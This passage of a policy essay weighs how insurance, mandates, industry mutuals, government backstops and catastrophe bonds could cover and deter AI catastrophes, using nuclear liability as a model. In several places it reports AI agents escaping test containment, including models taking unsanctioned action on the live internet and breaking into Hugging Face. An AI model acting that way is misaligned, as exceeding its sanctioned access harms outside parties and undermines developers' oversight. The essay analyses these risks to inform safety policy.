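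A fully insured \$100 billion AI disaster would use up about 8 percent of that surplus, so American insurers could in theory pay for it together. But the surplus belongs to many separate companies and also has to support all their other policies. Trout doubts that the combined limits of all US property and casualty policies exceed about ten times the surplus, although his own rough calculation gives \$30 trillion to \$45 trillion, or roughly 27 to 41 times. Either way, insurers rely on most policyholders not claiming at once. Verisk estimates that natural catastrophes alone cost insurers an average of \$171 billion a year worldwide, about two-thirds of it in the United States.

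Correlated losses reach the limit of a specialised market much sooner. The \$10 billion bill from the 1,000 policies is less than 1 percent of the US surplus but about two-thirds of the cyber premiums collected worldwide in 2024, which totalled nearly \$15 billion according to NAIC's *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025).

A large enough disaster would cost more than the whole insurance industry could pay, as Anthropic warns in its filing. Weil cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States \$16 trillion, about 12 times the industry's current surplus. He argues that an AI disaster could cost as much or more, and that no private pool of money could cover it. Governments would then have to decide whether to pay for part of the loss.

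### Precautions that prevent small and large losses

Insurers can still help prevent disasters too large for them to cover if, as Weil argues, the same precautions also prevent smaller losses. Suppose better containment for a developer's tests costs \$3 million a year and prevents \$4 million a year in ordinary claims. Those savings alone give the insurer a reason to require it. If the containment also halves a one-in-1,000 annual chance of a \$100 billion disaster, the public gains an expected \$50 million a year at no extra cost.

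**But the insurer will ask for too little containment.** Suppose even stronger containment would cost another \$10 million a year. It would prevent only \$1 million more a year in ordinary claims, but by halving the remaining chance of a disaster, it would also prevent \$25 million a year in expected harm. An insurer whose payout is capped at \$2 billion would save only about \$1.5 million a year, so it wouldn't ask for the stronger containment, even though the benefit to society far exceeds the cost.

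Weil's argument works best for agents that break out of their test environments. The UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 safety tests, according to CSIS. An insurer can learn from such escapes, and the barriers that prevent them might also stop a more dangerous agent. But CSIS says none of that summer's escapes caused substantial harm. An insurer that looks only at the cost of past claims would see little reason to demand better containment. It would also have to treat minor escapes as a warning that a costly one could follow.

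Insurance only partly addresses the theft of a model. An insurer might require strong access controls because they keep out ordinary criminals as well as spies. It has less reason to pay for the much more expensive defences needed against a foreign intelligence service if those prevent few additional claims.

If somebody used a model to make a biological weapon, the first claim could be for the disaster itself. Thousands of people might already have got dangerous answers from the model without hurting anyone, so nobody would have had reason to sue the developer. Monitoring that catches fraudsters might also catch the weapon-maker, but a filter for questions about dangerous viruses would prevent very few ordinary claims.

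Insurers might not have to pay for a disaster involving weapons. Trout considers it all but guaranteed that existing policies exclude nuclear and radiological harm, warlike acts and failures of critical infrastructure. He also thinks deliberate misuse is harder for insurers to prevent than accidents, partly because better security at one company can send attackers to another. If one developer's model refuses to help with a weapon, the user can try a rival's, so an insurer that covers only the first developer can avoid a claim even if the attack still happens.

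Some precautions against everyday losses make a widespread failure more likely. CrowdStrike's customers received updates automatically to give them the latest protection against hackers. That is sensible for each company, but it let one faulty update reach them all. CyberCube's *Five Lessons from the CrowdStrike Outage* suggests that clients with fewer routine losses may need to pay more for catastrophe risk, and vice versa.

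An AI developer faces the same choice when it discovers a new trick for getting around its safeguards. If it sends every client a new filter that day, it blocks the trick everywhere, but a fault in the filter could disrupt every client at once. If it starts with 1 percent of clients, it can catch a fault early, but the rest stay open to the trick for longer. An insurer with one client might prefer the immediate update, while an insurer with 1,000 clients has more reason to want the gradual one.

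Trout, more cautious than Weil, says that preventing smaller catastrophes should reduce the risk of human extinction to the extent that the two are correlated. They may well be correlated for agents that escape, but an insurer could be excellent at preventing ordinary claims and still leave the danger from biological weapons almost unchanged.

### Dangers insurers saw coming

Trout examined how insurers have priced four kinds of catastrophe and concluded that they do fairly well with dangers they recognise, even ones they can't measure precisely, but badly with dangers they haven't thought of. He judged their pricing mainly by the loss ratio, which is claims divided by premiums, and treated 40 to 60 percent as a normal target.

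In 2017, the WannaCry cyberattack cost insurers about \$60 million and NotPetya about \$3 billion, but the loss ratio for cyber policies that year was only 32.4 percent. Premiums stayed stable for the next two years. Trout takes this as a sign that insurers had priced such attacks well, but the loss ratio leaves out the \$1.4 billion that Merck alone claimed for NotPetya on its property policies, which weakens the evidence.

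Cyber loss ratios rose sharply in 2020 and 2021. Trout blames the pandemic, since the sudden move to remote work gave criminals new openings, and counts this as a failure to foresee pandemics. That explanation is reasonable, but it leaves the worst years out of cyber insurance's record, even though insurers have to pay the claims whichever danger they failed to foresee.

Life insurers had studied past epidemics and set aside capital for another one, and they coped fairly well with Covid-19. But insurers that covered businesses for lost income hadn't expected long lockdowns. Many thought their policies excluded pandemics, but courts ruled otherwise.

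Nuclear insurance is Trout's best example of pricing a rare disaster. American Nuclear Insurers has been profitable for decades, and its member insurers have gradually kept more of the risk instead of passing it to reinsurers. But after adjusting for inflation, the most it will pay has barely grown since 1957. Its success is therefore weak evidence that insurers could price a disaster far above that limit.

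Terrorism is the clearest example of an insurance market failing after a very large loss. Before September 11, 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism in ordinary business policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them \$32.5 billion, out of about \$80 billion in total damage. Many then excluded terrorism or charged far more to cover it. At O'Hare Airport in Chicago, the price per dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold.

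Insurers knew about terrorism before the September 11 attacks, which Trout calls unforeseen. Earlier attacks had caused hundreds of millions of dollars in damage, but American insurers had changed little about how they priced the risk. They didn't recognise how large the danger could be. Trout fairly adds that governments and financial markets didn't foresee the attacks either.

A good loss ratio can also come from luck. The insurer with 1,000 policies has a loss ratio of about 60 percent, within Trout's normal range, in almost every year until the year it owes \$10 billion. Decades of profit can show that an insurer prices common losses well, but not that it has priced a one-in-1,000-year failure correctly.

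Insurers have now recognised several of the largest AI dangers, including agents that act on their own and a single model failing at many businesses. By Trout's reasoning, that should help them set better prices if they offer cover. They may also respond as they did in the 1990s to the Y2K bug, which people feared would make computers misread the year 2000. Insurers excluded it from many policies but also pressed their clients to fix their software. In July 2026 the Insurance Services Office confirmed that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents, 11 days before OpenAI acknowledged that its models had broken into Hugging Face.

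## Compulsory cover, industry mutuals and government backstops

When the nuclear power industry began, private insurers would not cover its plants at any price the power companies could pay, according to CSIS. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which requires plant owners to buy liability insurance, makes the whole industry share the cost of a large accident, and caps what the industry owes. Several proposals for insuring AI developers copy parts of the Act. Such schemes can pay victims without giving anyone a reason to inspect the developer, so it is useful to compare them by who would lose money after an accident.

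### How reactor owners share a bill

The owners of each nuclear site have to buy \$500 million of cover from American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), whose engineers inspect the plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the average premium for a site with one reactor at about \$1.1 million in 2025. That is 0.22 percent of the limit, compared with the 6 to 10 percent insurers told Trout they might charge an AI developer for catastrophe cover. The \$500 million has to last for the life of the policy, according to ANI.

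If an accident costs more than \$500 million, the owners of every large reactor in the country share the excess equally, up to about \$158 million per reactor. These payments, called retrospective premiums because owners pay them only after the accident, could raise \$15 billion from the 95 reactors in the scheme. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains that a possible 5 percent surcharge would bring the total to about \$16.3 billion.

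Suppose an accident causes \$10 billion of damage. ANI pays \$500 million, and the owners pay \$100 million for each of the 95 reactors. The law limits the charge to \$24.7 million per reactor per year, so they have just over four years to pay. A company with 20 reactors would owe \$2 billion for an accident at another company's plant, which gives it a strong reason to care how other companies run their plants. But it owes the same amount per reactor however safe its own plants are, and ANI loses nothing more once the damage passes \$500 million.

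Congress would decide how to handle damage above the cap. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan involved three reactors and cost the public more than \$90 billion. Liability for a similar American accident would be capped at \$47.8 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service, leaving Congress or the victims to cover at least \$42 billion. Critics call the cap a subsidy for nuclear power. Supporters reply that victims get paid more quickly and reliably than they would through ordinary lawsuits, partly because owners must give up most of their legal defences after a severe release.

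No owner has yet had to pay a retrospective premium. The most expensive accident so far, at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost the insurers about \$71 million of the \$140 million then available. The scheme's record is therefore good evidence about its first layer but very little evidence about whether owners could raise \$15 billion in a crisis.

### Reactors and models

CSIS objects that AI models are very different from reactors. The United States has only about 100 commercial reactors, all in known places and licensed by one agency, and an accident at one does its damage nearby. A model runs inside millions of business processes, and one defect can cause losses at thousands of companies that share no regulator. CSIS concludes that an AI version of the scheme would need new ways to decide when it applies and to divide the first part of the loss between developers and the businesses that use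 their models.

The objection is strongest for the insurers of those businesses. There are even fewer developers than reactor owners, and when an agent breaks out of a test, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, the loss can start with one developer and one known victim. Licensing may be the more important difference. A reactor owner needs a licence to operate, so it can't ignore a requirement to buy insurance, but the United States doesn't license AI developers.

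Trout's 2024 proposal would bring some of the scattered losses back to the developer. He would make developers strictly and exclusively liable for catastrophes and for events that could easily have become catastrophes, so victims could sue only the developer. If a model used by 1,000 hospitals harmed their patients, the claims would go to the developer's insurer instead of to 1,000 hospital insurers, and insurers could put their capacity into one policy. The hospitals would have less reason to be careful, but Trout cites research suggesting that developers can usually prevent such accidents more cheaply than anyone else.

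He would also cap the developer's liability to keep insurance affordable. He reasons that a company can't pay more than it has, so a cap well above that amount would cost victims little. He suggested that raising the cap much beyond \$200 billion would not make developers more careful. That figure was reasonable in 2024, but Anthropic's cash and investments in September 2026, plus what it has raised since, exceed it. A \$200 billion cap might now excuse Anthropic from damages it could pay.

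### Two insurance mandates

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning AI researcher, has called on governments to make AI companies buy liability insurance, following the nuclear example. Trout supports the idea but warns that a badly written law would achieve very little. His 2025 paper compares two versions:

| | Broad mandate | Narrow mandate |
|---|---|---|
| **Who has to buy cover** | Many developers and businesses that use AI | The few developers of the most capable models |
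| **What it covers** | Many kinds of harm, including small accidents | Named catastrophes |
| **Minimum limit** | About \$100 million | \$2 billion or more |
| **Exclusions** | Insurers can add many | None for weapons of mass destruction, failures of critical infrastructure or widespread failures of AI agents |
| **Who can sell it** | Any insurer, including a captive | Only financially strong insurers, and no captive that insures just its owner |

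Trout expects that, under the broad mandate, several insurers would compete for the new customers. Some would charge too little, partly to win business and partly to collect claims data before their rivals. Insurers would mostly wait to see which claims arrived rather than study the risk in advance. They would exclude catastrophes if the law let them, and the largest developers would buy from their own captive insurers. Even if the law banned those exclusions, a \$100 million limit would not persuade an insurer to set up a team devoted to AI catastrophes. One person in the industry told Trout that the work might go to someone who was already busy.

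The narrow mandate would put far more of an insurer's money at risk on each developer, so waiting to learn from claims would be ruinous. But Trout expects the ordinary market to stop selling cover much above \$500 million. If no insurer offered a \$2 billion policy, the law would in effect ban the most advanced AI development, which he calls a pyrrhic victory. Weil argues that if a developer has to slow down because it can't afford the premium, the system is working. That makes sense when the premium reflects the danger, but it doesn't apply when insurers refuse to name a price.

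### A mutual or a compulsory pool

Trout proposes that governments give developers the chance to form a mutual, an insurer they own together, as nuclear operators did with Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. If developers don't form one, the government would require insurers to form a joint underwriting association, a pool in which many insurers share a risk that none of them wants alone. He prefers the mutual, but thinks the threat of the more expensive pool might be needed to get rival developers to cooperate.

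Suppose five developers each need \$2 billion of cover, and each has a 1 percent chance a year of a loss that uses it up. Their expected losses total \$100 million a year. A commercial insurer charging 10 percent of the limit would collect \$1 billion a year in premiums. A mutual could charge the same and return most of it in years without a claim. But if one member had such a loss before the mutual had built up any savings, each of the five would have to pay \$400 million, so every member would have a financial reason to want the others inspected.

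**A mutual would therefore keep someone with money at stake monitoring the developer.** Its members also employ most of the people who understand the models. Because the mutual would cover every developer, it could pay for inspections and safety research without then losing customers to a rival. A compulsory pool would also have that last advantage. But if 50 insurers each took an equal part of a \$2 billion policy, each would have only \$40 million at stake, so they would depend on the pool's own engineers.

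The members of a mutual might protect each other, because they would elect the board that had to refuse cover to one of them, and each could be next. Trout replies that nuclear operators have policed each other fairly well, which he attributes to peer pressure, their shared reputation and the constant possibility that the government would step in. A mutual of AI developers could have all three, but its members would also be competing to release the best model. A member might not want a rival's engineer reading its incident log, or might want an inspection to delay a rival's launch.

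A single insurer also has a reason to keep standards low, because courts may come to expect all its clients to adopt a new safeguard. If the insurer proved that a lock on the agents' approval setting worked and one developer adopted it, the other four could look negligent. According to Trout, such an insurer would help careless clients catch up with the industry standard but might resist raising the standard itself. This is another reason he favours strict liability.

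He is less concerned that insurers would lobby to limit their clients' liability. He notes that lawyers for injured people lobby on the other side, and a study of American liability reforms found surprisingly little sign of insurers' influence.

### Paying for a rival's disaster

Weil suggests going beyond a mutual and making every frontier developer liable for part of the damages if any one of them causes a catastrophe. What he calls shared residual liability would cover the damages left after the responsible developer and its insurer have paid all they can.

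Suppose one of the five developers causes a \$100 billion disaster, and it and its insurer can pay \$20 billion. Under shared liability, the other four would owe the remaining \$80 billion, or \$20 billion each. If the chance of the disaster is one in 1,000 a year, this liability costs the four an average of \$80 million a year in total, so they would have good reason to spend \$10 million a year on inspecting the fifth. Without shared liability, the disaster would hurt them only by damaging the reputation of AI companies.

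But even if rivals had a reason to inspect a developer, it could turn their inspector away unless the law or a mutual's rules required it to grant access. The established developers would also have a reason to keep newcomers out, since a start-up with \$50 million could leave them to pay almost the whole bill. This problem is much smaller for reactor owners, because the Price-Anderson Act limits their share to about \$158 million per reactor.

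Weil also proposes that courts award punitive damages after near misses. Suppose a developer has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of causing a \$1 trillion disaster but could pay only \$100 billion. The other \$900 billion amounts to \$90 million a year in expected harm that the developer has no financial reason to prevent. If the developer has a near miss about once a century, a court could make up the difference by awarding \$9 billion for each one, since a 1 percent annual chance of paying \$9 billion also has an expected cost of \$90 million a year.

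The developer could pay \$9 billion, which is the advantage of acting before the disaster. However, the court would have to estimate how often a near miss of this kind turns into a catastrophe. If it put the ratio at one in ten instead of one in 100, the award would be \$90 billion. The prospect of a \$9 billion award would also give the developer a strong reason to hide near misses, which underwriters need to know about. The damages would give the insurer a reason to inspect only if the policy covered them.

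Weil also wants insurers to publish their assessments of the developers they cover, including any dangers that premiums don't reflect, and to be liable if those assessments are false. He points out that American insurers already have to file their rates and policy wording with state regulators. Publication would let regulators and other developers check an insurer's reasoning. But if an event has never happened, it is hard to tell a deliberately false assessment of it from an honest mistake, so insurers might publish vague assessments for fear of being sued.

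### When the government pays

Every private scheme can pay only up to some limit, and under most of these proposals the government would cover at least some of the losses above it. *Reinsuring AI* and the nuclear-style schemes differ mainly in who pays before the government does.

*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes three layers of cover. Developers would have to buy private liability insurance, an industry pool would absorb recurring, non-catastrophic losses, and the federal government would reinsure extreme losses. The pool would give developers a stake in each other's ordinary accidents, but the government would cover the extreme losses, for which the Price-Anderson Act would charge the industry most.

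In July 2026, a coalition that included the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, Aon and researchers at AI developers outlined a version closer to the nuclear scheme. According to CSIS, private cover would pay about the first \$500 million, then an industry pool would pay up to the low tens of billions, and then the government would pay. If five developers shared a \$20 billion pool equally, each would have \$4 billion at stake in the others' safety, about 25 times what an owner risks on each reactor. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a summary of the coalition's report, lists a developer mutual, catastrophe bonds and government backstops as possible tools for the most extreme risks.

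The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 is the usual example of a backstop that requires less of the industry. Once the Treasury secretary has certified an attack, the government shares the cost of extreme terrorism losses with insurers, up to a total of \$100 billion a year. Trout says government pressure got insurers to offer terrorism cover again after September 11, and that they then tried to model the risk. But the July coalition warned that the programme works as a subsidy and cited evidence that it has created moral hazard.

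Suppose an insurer sells a \$2 billion policy to a developer that has a 1 percent chance each year of claiming the full amount. A safeguard that halves this risk would save the insurer an average of \$10 million a year. If the government agrees to cover 80 percent of any loss above \$200 million at no charge, the insurer's largest loss falls to \$560 million and the safeguard saves it only \$2.8 million a year. An inspection that costs \$5 million a year is then no longer worth paying for, because it costs more than the safeguard saves.

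CSIS therefore wants federal money to cover losses beyond what the industry's money can pay, not to replace that money, and wants Congress to wait for better data on AI losses before committing any. A promise to pay can make insurers and developers less careful long before anyone claims on it, so CSIS isn't quite right that the backstop "would cost nothing" if private insurers manage on their own and it never pays out. Congress would also have to define which model failures count, how large the loss must be and who decides, or the first disaster could lead to years of litigation like Merck's over NotPetya.

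A government can limit moral hazard by charging developers for its backstop. Trout proposes that it act as the insurer of last resort and set each developer's fee according to risk, which would work like a tax on the harm the developer might do to others. In the \$1 trillion example, the government would charge \$90 million a year to cover the \$900 billion that nobody else could pay. A developer that halved the risk would save \$45 million a year, even if its private insurer ignored losses of that size.

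This works only if the charge depends on the risk. The US fund for oil spills gets its money mainly from a fixed tax on each barrel, so a careful company pays the same per barrel as a careless one. Trout expects funds like this to create the worst moral hazard of any kind of insurance, and thinks they make sense only alongside strict regulation. For AI, government officials would have to tell a one-in-10,000 risk from a one-in-5,000 risk, and they don't lose their own money if they get it wrong. Trout suggests that prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, might eventually help, but says they need considerable work. People who correctly bet on a one-in-10,000 disaster could also have trouble collecting their winnings.

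The government can use penalties instead. It pays the full nuclear liability of the contractors that run the Energy Department's sites, but it can fine them for breaking safety rules, and their directors and employees can face criminal charges if they break the rules knowingly and wilfully. The penalties give contractors a reason to follow the rules even though they would pay no damages after an accident, but the inspections are done by officials rather than insurers.

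### Selling the risk to investors

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes raising money from investors through catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a separate company, which keeps it in safe assets, and the developer pays them a high yearly return. If a defined AI catastrophe happens, the company uses the money to pay for the damage, and the investors lose some or all of it. Unlike an insurer, the company can't fall short of what it has promised to pay, because it holds the full amount from the start.

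The article assumes that investors would lose an average of 2 percent of their money a year and would want four to six times that, or 8 to 12 percent, for taking an uncertain risk. A developer would therefore pay 10 to 14 percent of the amount covered each year. If five developers each paid \$10 million a year, they could support between about \$350 million and \$500 million of cover, less than 1 percent of a \$100 billion loss. According to the article, the market could reach \$3 billion to \$5 billion within years.

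Part of each developer's payment would depend on an independent index of its safety practices, based on outside audits and published measurements. Safer developers would pay less. But the people who compile the index wouldn't lose money if it was wrong. Weil makes the same criticism of IVOs, the licensed inspectors that developers would choose and pay. The investors would lose money, but an investor with \$5 million in a \$500 million bond has little reason to pay for its own inspection.

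Deciding when the bond should pay is also difficult. Waiting for a court judgment would be accurate but slow. The bond could pay when a measurable event occurs, such as a model gaining access to more than a set amount of resources, but someone would have to choose an event that reliably signals a catastrophe. A third option is to pay when AI losses across the industry pass a certain level. That avoids arguments about whose model was responsible, but it also weakens each developer's reason to be careful. One compromise suggested in the article is to set the money aside when the event occurs and release it after a court confirms liability.

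An AI disaster would probably also drive down technology shares, so investors could lose on both at once. The article suggests they hedge by betting against those shares. An investor whose bet was large enough would make money from a disaster and have no reason to want the developer inspected.

### Small developers and public regulators

Anthropic could easily afford the \$200 million a year that a compulsory \$2 billion policy might cost, but most start-ups could not. Trout's mandate avoids most of this problem because it applies only to frontier developers. If lawmakers included smaller ones, he says, the required cover could increase with the scale of their activities. The Congressional Research Service describes a similar rule for small nuclear reactors, whose owners need at most \$74 million of cover. The government pays for damage above their insurance, up to a total of \$560 million.

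A reactor's size is a reasonable guide to how much harm it can do, but a company's size may be a worse guide to how much harm its AI can do. A small company with few customers or employees could release a dangerous model for anyone to download. An insurance requirement based on what the model can do would apply to this company, but the company might not be able to afford the policy.

Trout also argues that banning captives protects competition. If the largest developers could insure themselves, they would have no reason to join a mutual, and their smaller rivals would have to look for cover in a market that barely exists.

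Another worry is that governments would leave safety to insurers and never build their own expertise. CSIS acknowledges that insurers are not democratically accountable and don't have to consider the public interest beyond their own losses. It responds that legislation has often been politically impossible or out of date by the time it passed. Trout takes the worry seriously but notes that private and public oversight can strengthen each other. Insurers have sometimes developed a safety measure and then lobbied the government to require it, as they did with airbags. Both governments and insurers have inspected nuclear plants for decades.

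The 2026 laws in Illinois and Connecticut deal with outside audits or licensed inspectors. The FRONTIER Act would too, though Weil thinks an amendment could link that bill to insurance. China has gone further in organising state support for cover. In March, four government agencies there issued guidelines calling for a national system of risk reserves to back insurance in priority technologies, including AI. CSIS says the guidelines are mainly meant to get businesses to adopt these technologies faster.
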